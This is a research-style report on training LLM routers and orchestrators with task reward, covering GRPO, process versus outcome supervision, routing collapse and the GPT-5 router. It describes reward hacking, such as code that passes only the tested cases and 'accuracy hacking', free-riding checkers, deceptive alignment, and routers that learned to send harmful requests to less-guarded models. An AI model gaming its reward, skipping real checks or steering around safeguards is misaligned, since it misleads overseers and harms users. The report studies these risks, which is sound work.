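# Training LLM agent systems to route and delegate for task reward: methods and risks

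## Designed and trained agent systems, and why the difference matters for safety

A multi-agent system is software in which several language models work on one task and pass text to each other. Each model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a file editor and reading their results. The agents need a coordinator. The simplest is a router, which only picks the model or agent that handles a request. Larger systems have an orchestrator, a language model that splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents (its sub-agents), combines their results and decides when to stop.

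Developers used to write the rules for how agents coordinate. They drew a flow chart, wrote a prompt for each role and revised both when results were poor. Increasingly, they leave this work to an automatic procedure that runs the system on many tasks, scores the results and keeps whatever raised the score. This research is recent. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) selected 51 works on teams of language models, nearly all from a single eighteen-month period.

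The change from designed to trained systems matters for safety because people initially know less about a trained system. Someone who writes the division of labour can explain why each part is there, but if a training procedure finds it by trial, people initially know only that it scored well on the training tasks.

### An example system

Suppose a web shop's checkout applies discount codes twice, and the company gives the bug to a system of five agents. The orchestrator passes the bug report to a planner, which reads the program and plans two corrections, one to the function that computes the price and one to the page that sends the discount code to that function. The orchestrator assigns the first correction to coder A and the second to coder B. A checker then runs the shop's own tests, reads both changes and reports whether they fit together. If they don't, the orchestrator sends the work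 back; otherwise it merges the changes and stops. A separate set of tests, which the agents cannot see, then runs on the changed program, and the system scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This score for the system's final result is the task reward.

The layout is ordinary and combines two of the six patterns that Zhang found recurring in the literature: a central orchestrator with sub-agents, and a trio of planner, executor and critic. The orchestration trace is the record of a run: which agents the orchestrator started, what it delegated, what the agents told each other, and how it combined their results. A trace may also include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Legibility is how well a person can tell from the trace what the system did and why.

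A developer can fix each of the following parts by hand or let the score shape it.

| Part | Fixed by people | Learned from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | A rule sends pricing code to coder A and web pages to coder B | The orchestrator comes to favour whichever coder has succeeded on similar jobs |
| Split of the task | The prompt demands one plan, two coding jobs and one check | The orchestrator learns how many jobs to create, and whether to call the planner at all |
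| Messages | Every job description has set fields: file, fault, desired behaviour | The agents drift towards whatever wording goes with passing tests |
| Agents' weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) | The developer uses the models as they come | Training adjusts the numbers after each batch of attempts |

The rows are largely independent. A company might train the orchestrator and freeze the other four agents, or write every coordination rule and train only the coders. It might also leave all the weights unchanged and use workflow search, in which a program tests and revises prompts and agent arrangements and keeps those that score best. The search produces text and code that a person can read, although there may be no human reasoning behind them. End-to-end training goes furthest, adjusting the system's parts by the score of the final result without judging each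 part by its own standard. A plan then counts as good when the hidden tests pass.

Designed and trained systems are therefore two ends of a range, and a finding about systems at one point in that range may not hold at another. For example, if a prompted orchestrator and a trained one both mislead their users, the causes may be quite different.

### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training on a score. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for training. For the web shop, a rollout runs from the fault report to the merged repair. The reward is the rollout's score. Training samples many rollouts, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce the text it wrote in the higher-scoring ones.

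How much better than expected was a given rollout? One common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional network to estimate what to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network, which saves memory. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group. They devised it for a single model doing mathematics. By Zhang's account it has become the default in most papers on multi-agent training. Its central quantity is the advantage of rollout i:

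A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

Say the five agents attempt the repair four times and earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the rewards lie 0.5 above or below it. The squared distances are all 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the text of the two successful rollouts more likely and that of the two failures less likely, within limits that the algorithm sets on the size of each update. (This is the population form of the standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out and which divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one fewer, as some software does, would give about ±0.87.)

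If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *RePO* (2025) connects this limitation with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

In the basic method, a rollout's advantage applies to all the text that the model in training wrote during it. If the checker in the second successful attempt had approved both changes without running any tests, and the coders happened to have made no mistakes, its approval would get the same +1 as the coders' good work. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, message or decision contributed to the final score, and doing this badly can reward free-riding agents. Some developers add an orchestration reward, an extra score for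 how the system organised the work, based for example on the speed-up from working in parallel or the number of finished subtasks.

A well-documented case of training on results alone involves a single model rather than a team. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 outputs for each question. The reward covered the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the successor model, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. This is a mild example of a larger worry, that training can change behavior the reward leaves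 unconstrained and that correcting the change can reduce performance.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed, without doing the intended task. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes a 2017 example in which researchers wanted a learning system (not a language model) to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, which is well off the ground when the brick is stacked, but also when it is upside down. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it.

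The reward was a proxy for the task, and training increased the reward even when that no longer meant doing the task better. This does not require any intent to cheat. In the web shop, the proxy is the hidden test suite. A price function that returned correct totals only for the kinds of order in the tests would earn a reward of 1 but give wrong prices to customers who placed other kinds of order.

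Developers choose rewards with this in mind. DeepSeek-AI scored reasoning tasks by fixed rules, comparing answers with known solutions and running code against test cases, because it had observed that learned reward models (networks trained to grade outputs) were susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. When it needed a learned model of human preferences, it used that reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Fixed rules reduce the risk of hacking but do not eliminate it, since a test suite covers only some of what its writers care about.

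### The case for human-designed decomposition

If the trouble starts with optimising a proxy for what people want, one remedy is to judge the work by how it is done. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which divide a task in a way people can understand and have their reasoning steps supervised directly, to outcome-based systems, which are optimised end to end and supervised on the final result. People already trust some things on process alone. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not seen earlier telescopes of its kind unfold.

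A process-based version of the web-shop system would train the planner on plans that engineers had rated, the coders on reviewed code and the checker on known faults. It would not use the hidden tests in training. Ought expected that such systems would have no outcome measure to game and could tackle work whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as policy decisions or forecasts over decades.

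In discussing MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, Ought says that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components". One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training optimised all three together for reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. The same doubt applies to the role names in an agent team's prompts. After enough end-to-end training, a component called "checker" gives outputs that helped the score, but experiments are needed to show whether it still checks anything.

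Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between. WebGPT, a question-answering model that searches the web, kept a recognisable step in which it writes a search query, but it learned its queries from how highly people rated the final answers. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* (2023) objects that even in a process-based system, a step that people can read is itself the outcome of a black-box computation. People can inspect Coder A's report that it has corrected the rounding, but not the computation that produced the report. The objection seems right, but it weakens the proposal rather than defeating it, because cutting a task into short steps limits how much can happen between one readable point and the next.

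The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar thinking to language-model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), calling them "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". By agents he meant systems whose language-model parts solve tasks humans can understand and connect through interfaces humans can understand. He had several reasons, which should be considered separately because training may undermine one without undermining another.

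One reason is that an agent such as AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to pursue a goal, takes steps that a human who understood the goal would rate highly. The model guesses what people would do at each step, so it tends to drop sub-plans that people would find unacceptable, and nobody has to specify the kind of measurable goal that invites reward hacking. This protection no longer holds once training selects the steps by task reward, because a step that no human would approve then survives if it raises the score.

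Another reason is that a system can be equally useful with less capable individual models if the arrangement of agents supplies some of the ability. Christiano was thinking of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims. He tied that risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end, and thought it less likely the more a system relies on interfaces that people designed. A team with frozen coders and fixed message forms keeps this benefit even if its orchestrator is trained. Training all five agents and their messages together loses much of the benefit, because developers are then optimising the whole team end to end.

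The last reason, a practical one, is that breaking a task into parts humans understand makes it easier to tell what the system is doing and why, and gives people places to intervene. The company can read the plan before any coding starts, rewrite coder B's instructions, or require a second check. People can still intervene at these points when the system learns which agent to choose, but doing so may be of little use when it learns what messages to send, because people may not be able to tell what the messages mean.

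All of these were arguments about prompted agents. Christiano's post included no experiment comparing a designed team with a trained one, and he revised it to clarify that he was endorsing better scaffolding (the prompts and ordinary code around a model), not better ways of optimising agents end to end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a stronger claim on a similar basis. They estimated, by judgement rather than measurement, that the rise of agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files of ordinary language should cut one's probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that the text in the plan file actually guides the agent's actions. A surrounding program can arrange this, but end-to-end training could alter it.

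Training does not necessarily remove these advantages. Christiano favoured a kind of reinforcement learning in which an action's reward depends on an overseer's evaluation of the action rather than on its consequences. This approach is also known as myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

### Whether developers will keep the design

A safer way of building systems helps only if people keep using it. Ought acknowledged that a developer can almost always do better on any single metric by training end to end, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in vision and language processing. It hoped that an advanced process-based system might preserve its structure by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the components' roles, even if the change improved results.

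In a comment on the post, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people maintaining a system would install such a reviewer. He wrote that in any concrete deployment they would face "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". In the web shop, somebody will notice that a larger share of repairs pass the tests when the orchestrator learns from the test results, and anyone arguing against training it this way will have to point to harms that nobody has yet seen.

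Vendrov saw pressure in both directions. Modular systems can be cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training a general component. His example was a robot arm that uses a general vision network and a general action network instead of one network trained for that arm. Maintainers also have a selfish reason for caution, since a system optimised for an outcome on one set of tasks may misbehave on unfamiliar ones. In a separate comment, he questioned whether process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. Knowing what a system was optimised for, and in what environment, might help him predict its failures better than reading thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome well. This is a serious objection to large hand-built systems, but it is weaker against five agents exchanging plain English,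 and it depends on the reward being close to what people want.

His main objection is a prediction about developers, and the public record as of May 2026 gives it some support. Zhang identified the Agent Swarm in Moonshot AI's Kimi models as the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but the companies have not publicly disclosed whether they train coordination.

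Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed, in the comments under Christiano's post, about how much of the safety advantage such training removes. Habryka expected end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments to become more common, improve performance greatly, and produce agents that are hard to audit. He predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful to what produces the answer, and that the code agents write for their sub-problems would become less readable. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would improve performance only marginally. He also expected models trained that way to keep using reasoning steps that are at least superficially comprehensible to humans, and to keep breaking tasks into pieces that people can understand.

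## How a router learns which model to use

The router is the simplest part of an agent system to train. In the web shop, it might decide whether a bug report goes to a cheap coding model or an expensive one. Because the decision is so small, researchers can run every model on every request and see what each choice produces. That is much harder with a whole team of agents, so routers make it unusually easy to see how learning from a score affects coordination.

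Many routers give request x to the model m with the highest value of

q_m(x) − λc_m

Here q_m(x) is the estimated quality of the model's answer, for example the probability that it is correct, c_m is the cost of using the model, and λ sets how much quality the developer will give up to save one unit of cost. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that if the estimates are accurate, this rule gives the highest expected accuracy for a given expected budget.

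Suppose a weak model has quality 0.70 and cost 1, and a strong model has quality 0.80 and cost 10. At λ = 0.01, the weak model scores 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 and the strong model scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the strong model gets the request. At λ = 0.02, the scores are 0.68 and 0.60, so the weak model gets it. Developers know the prices fairly well but have to guess the qualities. If the router underestimates the strong model's quality by two points at λ = 0.01, that model's score drops to 0.68 and the request goes to the weak model, even though the strong model's quality is ten points higher.

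### Learning from human preferences

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024), a prominent early system, took its estimates from people's votes. The researchers started with 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Most pairs of models had rarely been compared, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers and called the top two strong and the third weak. The router learned to predict, from the request alone, the probability that a strong model would win the vote. It sends the request to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold serves the same purpose as λ, and raising it saves money.

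The researchers tested the router with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, and compared it with a router that chose at random. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, random routing had to send 49% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models. The best of the trained routers needed 25%, and only 13% after the researchers added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data. Their largest reported saving, 3.66 times, comes from this test and is therefore relative to random routing. The accompanying claim of 95% of GPT-4's quality is also less impressive than it sounds, because Mixtral alone must have reached about 89%. The routed system scored 8.8 and GPT-4 scored 9.3, and since 8.8 is halfway between the two models' scores, Mixtral must have scored about 8.3.

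The votes helped much less with other kinds of question. Routers trained on them alone did about as well as random routing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and slightly worse than random routing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers made all the routers better than random on MMLU, where the best one cut costs by a factor of 1.41.

### Learning from correct answers

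When the training questions have known answers, developers can run every model on each question, record which ones succeed and train a predictor on those records. These labels are more direct than votes, but they are noisy, because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. The noise also affects how routers are judged. Researchers often compare them with an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that succeeded, if any did. If two models each have a 50% chance on a question and each tries once, the oracle has a 75% chance of success, but a real router has only a 50% chance because it can't predict which model will get lucky. For pools of open models, *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (Chen, 2026) attributes 12–36% of the reported gap between routers and the oracle to this noise.

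As one remedy, *Breaking the Tie* (2026) groups similar requests and trains the router on each model's average performance across the group. The resulting router was more accurate than competing routers on mathematics, coding and inference benchmarks. Group averages are steadier than single results, but a router trained on them may learn more about a request's topic than its difficulty.

More elaborate predictors seem to add little. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares a dozen designs, which score between 0.804 and 0.821 when cost is ignored. A simple method that looks up the most similar past requests scores within 0.001 of the best design.

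Wang and colleagues also built a router of this kind. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of models that failed it, using the results of 26 models on 2,508 training questions. Their router estimates difficulty from the internal activity of a language model reading the question, then sends hard questions to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its accuracy at every budget was within noise of choosing randomly between the two models at the same cost. The saving came from choosing a good pair of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash cost 96% less than Opus 5 and was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate, so any router could add very little.

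### Learning by trial over several calls

Reinforcement learning removes the need to label each model in advance. Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, used a language model with three billion parameters as the router. It reasons in text, then either answers or sends a question to one of six larger models, reads the reply and continues, with at most four such calls. It can also break the original question into smaller ones, which brings it close to an orchestrator. The researchers trained it on 14,000 questions, half of them from a set that requires combining several facts, with this reward:

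reward = format + (1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness

Format is −1 if the output breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. Correctness is 1 if the answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. Cheapness ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for smaller models and shorter replies, and α sets its weight. To limit reward hacking, the researchers set correctness and cheapness to 0 whenever the format is wrong.

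On average over seven sets of questions, the better version of Router-R1 gave an exactly matching answer 41.6% of the time. Always calling the largest model in the pool gave one 33.8% of the time. The routers trained on correctness labels did worse than that in this test, reaching 31.4% at best.

However, α was zero in that main experiment, so training ignored cost. The researchers reported costs for four of the question sets, and two of them show the pattern:

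| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Cost | 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 29.6% | 20.2 | 27.4% | 20.1 |
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 38.8% | 150.6 | 43.4% | 150.8 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 31.8% | 32.3 | 23.6% | 31.4 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 24.4% | 5.5 | 25.2% | 6.5 |

Across the four sets, the most accurate version cost between 5.6 and 7.5 times as much as always calling the largest model. At α = 0.9, Router-R1 cost about 30% as much as the largest model, but its accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower. Extra spending alone doesn't explain the gain at α = 0, since an untrained router that split questions and made several calls cost even more and did much worse. Training did teach the model to use its calls well, but it didn't make the system both cheaper and more accurate than always calling the largest model.

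In an example run in the paper, Router-R1 is asked which of two films has the director who died earlier. It collects death dates of October 2017 for one director and August 2018 for the other, notes that the second man died later, and then concludes that he died earlier. The answer matches the key, so it would earn full marks for correctness despite the contradiction. The reward also doesn't depend on how the chosen model got its answer, so a router trained on test results could come to favour agents that cheat on tests.

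### Routing collapse

Routing collapse is the tendency of a trained router to send nearly everything to one model, whatever the request. Lai, Chen and Ye studied it in *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) using RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded results for 11 models. As the budget rose, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4, while an oracle that chose the cheaper model in a tie used it for fewer than 20%. For 94.7% of requests, at least two affordable models with different prices did equally well, so there was plenty of money to save.

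In the worked example, small errors reverse close choices, which suggests an explanation. Lai and a co-author gave this explanation in an earlier version of their work, according to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). In the revised version, the researchers call it insufficient, because random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. When they added symmetric noise to the models' scores, the expensive model won about half of the close choices. When they also added a small fixed bonus for models that had done well overall in training, it won 79.3% of them.

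They then looked for such a bonus in trained routers by splitting each model's score into its average over all requests and the part that changed with the request. One regression-based router preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of close choices. Using only the averages, it did so in 98.6% of them, and using only the request-specific part, in fewer than half. So in close choices the router mostly relied on what it had learned about which model is best in general. *LLMRank* (2025) similarly reports that many routing methods end up sending most requests to the single best model at a given price. Lai and colleagues propose training routers to rank the cheaper model higher whenever two are about equally good, which improved cost efficiency on all four benchmarks they used.

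A router can also collapse towards the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of requests, so a router that always chose it would be right 79.3% of the time. The trained router was right on 79.27% of 3,000 test requests. It sent 621 requests to too small a model and only one to too large a model. Training on shuffled labels gave almost the same accuracy, which is strong evidence that the router had learned nothing useful from the requests. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss this. On medical exam questions, where the smallest model was sufficient less often, the router's accuracy dropped to 39.2%.

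### Following the topic instead of the difficulty

A router that uses several models may still choose between them by a request's subject rather than its difficulty. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave the trained RouteLLM routers simple requests that the weak model could answer as well as the strong one. Two of the routers sent every simple coding task to the strong model, GPT-4o, along with 98% and 100% of the simple arithmetic problems. When the researchers added mathematical or coding keywords to requests on other subjects, an average of 98% switched to the strong model. Some of this depends on the threshold. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions going to the strong model from 100% to zero. But changing the threshold can't separate easy mathematics questions from hard ones if the router's estimate reflects only the subject.

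Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial products. They tested six routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions, and none beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same cost. The worst was 10.5 points less accurate than that random choice. The routers were barely more likely to send harder questions to stronger models, and the association between difficulty and model strength never exceeded 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to one model. Real users' requests may differ from benchmark questions, and the researchers ran each model only once per question, but the pattern held across products from several companies.

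Their explanation is that the usual objective rewards some of this behaviour. Under the formula, the strong model gets a request only if its advantage in quality exceeds λ times the difference in cost. With the prices in the worked example and λ = 0.01, it needs an advantage of at least 0.09. To see when it has one, Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

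1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

Suppose a strong model has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances of answering correctly are 0.73 and 0.27, so the router picks the strong model for its advantage of 0.46. At difficulty 5, their chances are about 0.05 and 0.01, and the advantage is only 0.04, so the router sends the harder question to the weak model. This is the right choice because the strong model would almost certainly fail too, and its extra cost would be wasted.

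Answer length has a similar effect, since long answers cost more but count the same toward accuracy. Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of questions with the shortest expected answers to the expensive model. Accuracy was within 1.6 points of what they got by sending it the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price. They call this accuracy hacking. It resembles reward hacking because the score improves without the router matching effort to difficulty, which is what people imagine it does.

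Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues think users would rather have the stronger model try a question that probably neither model can solve, but they present this as a judgement that readers may reject. The formula is right for a company that wants the most correct answers per dollar, but it works less well when some wrong answers do far more harm than others, because it counts every request equally.

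### Where harmful requests go

Models differ in how reliably they refuse dangerous requests, so a router that considers only quality and cost also affects safety. Kassem and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. One router sent 4% of the requests to GPT-4o, another 8% and a third 48%. Mistral-7B complied with all of the requests. GPT-4o refused them all in their plain form but complied with 60% when the researchers rewrote them using persuasion techniques.

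These routers learned to avoid the better-guarded model, though nobody intended it. The researchers traced the pattern to the training data, which contained requests very similar to most of the harmful ones that went to Mistral-7B. One possible reason is that people who ask for something harmful tend to vote against a model that refuses, which would teach the router that the strong model does badly on such requests.

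Of two commercial routers that Amazon offers, one sent 69.3% of the plain harmful requests to the larger of two Llama models, and the other sent 10% to the stronger of two Claude models. The researchers didn't measure how often those four models complied, so the results don't show whether any of these requests got a harmful answer. People can also manipulate routers by how they word a request.

### The router in GPT-5

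OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a learned router that served hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5 was a set of stronger and weaker models, though Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed it was a single model. The router mainly chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. SemiAnalysis quotes OpenAI's launch text, which listed three signals used to keep training the router: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or how it combined these signals, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the training methods and data as undisclosed too.

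Each signal could reward something other than a good choice of model. A user who switches models may want a better answer or just a faster one. Training on preference rates could teach the router to favour models whose answers please people over models whose answers are right. Measured correctness would counter that, but only for requests whose answers OpenAI can check. These risks are inferences from the list of signals, and public information about the router's history does not show that it learned any of these habits.

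OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-5's router had failed on launch day and promised clearer ways for users to request deeper reasoning themselves, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 as Default, Restores GPT-4o for Plus Subscribers*.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing automatically for free users and those on its $5 subscription, and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Subscribers on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router at the time. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had also reduced the number of daily active users, who preferred speed to better answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* credits the news to WIRED and argues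 that OpenAI should have taught people why slower answers can be better. OpenAI overrode the router because of how people reacted to it, but this is little evidence of whether the training signals had made the router's choices better or worse.

Since the GPT-5.6 models came out in July 2026, OpenAI has let users make more of this choice themselves. According to OpenAI, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna by default and can press a Think button for harder questions, while Plus and Pro subscribers have a slider they can raise for work that needs more thought.

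## How an orchestrator learns to divide and delegate work

A router passes a request on unchanged, while an orchestrator also decides what tasks the job involves. In the web shop, it could give the whole bug to one coder, or ask for a diagnosis first and then order two corrections and a check. Researchers can try every model on every request, but they can't try every plan because the possibilities are endless. They therefore let the orchestrator generate plans and train it on the results.

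### One training step

Suppose the company trains only the orchestrator and leaves the planner, coders and checker as they are. The orchestrator reads the bug report and writes a plan, the other agents carry it out, and the hidden tests score the result. The training program does this four times with the same report. In two attempts, the plan has a coder reproduce the double discount before changing anything, and both repairs pass. The other two plans skip that step, and their repairs fail. GRPO then adjusts the orchestrator's weights to make the two successful plans more likely and the two failed ones less likely. The coders' weights stay the same, however good or bad their code was.

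Sub-agents with frozen weights are part of the orchestrator's environment, much like a search engine. Zhang describes freezing them as the cheapest way to train an orchestrator and the most common in practice. It also simplifies credit assignment, because only one model is learning. The drawback is that the sub-agents never improve, although the orchestrator can learn to work around their weaknesses.

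Training still assigns credit only roughly to the orchestrator's own decisions. If a good plan fails because a coding sub-agent mistypes a variable name, training makes the good plan less likely. Zhang points out the harder problem that when a run with a sub-agent succeeds, we can't tell from that run whether it would have succeeded without the sub-agent. *COLLATOR* (2026) likewise argues that a reward for the executed result does not, by itself, identify what each orchestration decision contributed.

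Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which one to choose, what to tell it, how to combine the results and when to stop. Three systems from 2025 learn different parts of this job. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian et al., 2025) presents Puppeteer, which picks one agent at a time. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) describes a small model trained at Sakana AI to write complete plans. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B, which calls other models as tools and takes account of costs and the user's preferences.

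| | Puppeteer | Conductor | Orchestrator-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A Llama-3.1 variant, 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| Output | The next agent to act | A whole plan of up to five steps | The next call to a model or tool, for up to 50 turns |
| Instructions to sub-agents | Each agent has a fixed prompt | The Conductor writes them | The orchestrator writes them |
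| Combining results | Majority vote | The last step's output is the answer | The orchestrator reads each result before its next call |
| Reward | Correctness minus computing cost | Valid format and correctness | Correctness, money, time and preferred tools |

### Puppeteer: choosing the next agent

Each agent in Puppeteer combines a language model, a way of working and a set of tools. One agent breaks problems down, another criticises, another summarises, and a special agent ends the run. At each step, the orchestrator reads the state of the task and selects which agent acts next. It resembles a router that runs repeatedly, because it doesn't write instructions for the agents. By default, a run has at most four steps and can explore up to three paths in parallel.

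Leaving out a small discount for later steps, the reward for a run of T steps is

r − λ(C_1 + … + C_T), with C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality grade between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. F reflects the computing used, φ is the maximum number of steps, and λ, which Dang and colleagues set to 0.1, is the weight of the penalty for computing. Each step adds a larger penalty than the one before. If F is 1 and φ is 4, the total reward for a correct answer is about 0.98 after one step and 0.81 after four. For a wrong answer it is −0.02 after one step and −0.19 after four, so when the orchestrator can't solve a task, it gets a higher reward by stopping early. Training uses REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO and scales the update for every choice in a run by the run's reward.

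The most informative results compare Puppeteer before and after training, since the agents are the same. With a pool of large models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.689 to 0.773. The benchmarks covered arithmetic with large numbers, exam questions, writing software and writing sentences. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the arithmetic and software scores fell. Weak agents can't fully explain the smaller gain, because training raised the average from 0.507 to 0.615 when every agent ran on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed small pool had started much higher, which may have left the orchestrator less to gain.

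Training also made the system cheaper. With large models, the orchestrator learned to use fewer agents per task. With the mixed small pool, it used about as many as before and saved money mainly by choosing cheaper agents. Allowing longer chains or more paths than the default raised costs and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### The Conductor: writing the whole plan

The Conductor reads a problem, reasons about it, and writes three lists of equal length. For each step, the first list names the worker, the second gives its instruction, and the third specifies which earlier results it may read. In one example, where the problem is to count certain stretches of a list of numbers, the Conductor assigns one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python, and gives the second model access to the first one's work. The third list can also be used to withhold information.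 In the web shop, a Conductor could show the checker the new code but not the coder's argument for why it is right.

A plan that software can't parse into the three lists earns 0. A valid plan earns 0.5 if the final answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The 0.5 reward helps only while some plans are still malformed. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the spread, so once every plan in a group is valid, rewards of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1 would, and the Conductor learns only from whether the answers are correct.

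Nielsen and colleagues trained the orchestrator on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, using 200 updates. Its seven workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The table below compares the orchestrator with the best single worker on each benchmark when every model could reason at full length.

| Benchmark | Conductor | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|
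| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.9% | 82.9% (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.9% | 37.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.3% | 90.8% (GPT-5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.5% | 84.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

These gains range from 0.4 to 2.7 points, with an average of three worker calls per problem. The gains were much larger in a separate comparison under tighter limits. On AIME 2025, the Conductor scored 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for the best workers. It also beat workers that revised their own answers up to five times, so the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement.

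Early in training, the orchestrator gave sensible instructions but did not have answers checked. By the end, it used planners, told workers to share their reasoning, and added steps to verify and refine answers. It typically used two workers for multiple-choice questions and three or four for hard programming problems, although the reward did not penalize extra steps. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with three billion parameters. It settled on the same mix of workers as the larger model but scored lower on programming, which they attribute to the larger model's better instructions. If so, delegating well requires writing good instructions as well as choosing the right agent, and a router can't learn to write them.

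The Conductor sets its plan before any work starts. To change this, the researchers briefly trained it to call itself as a worker, so that it could read the first result and either accept it or write a new plan. This raised its BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0% but made no difference on AIME.

### ToolOrchestra: paying for help

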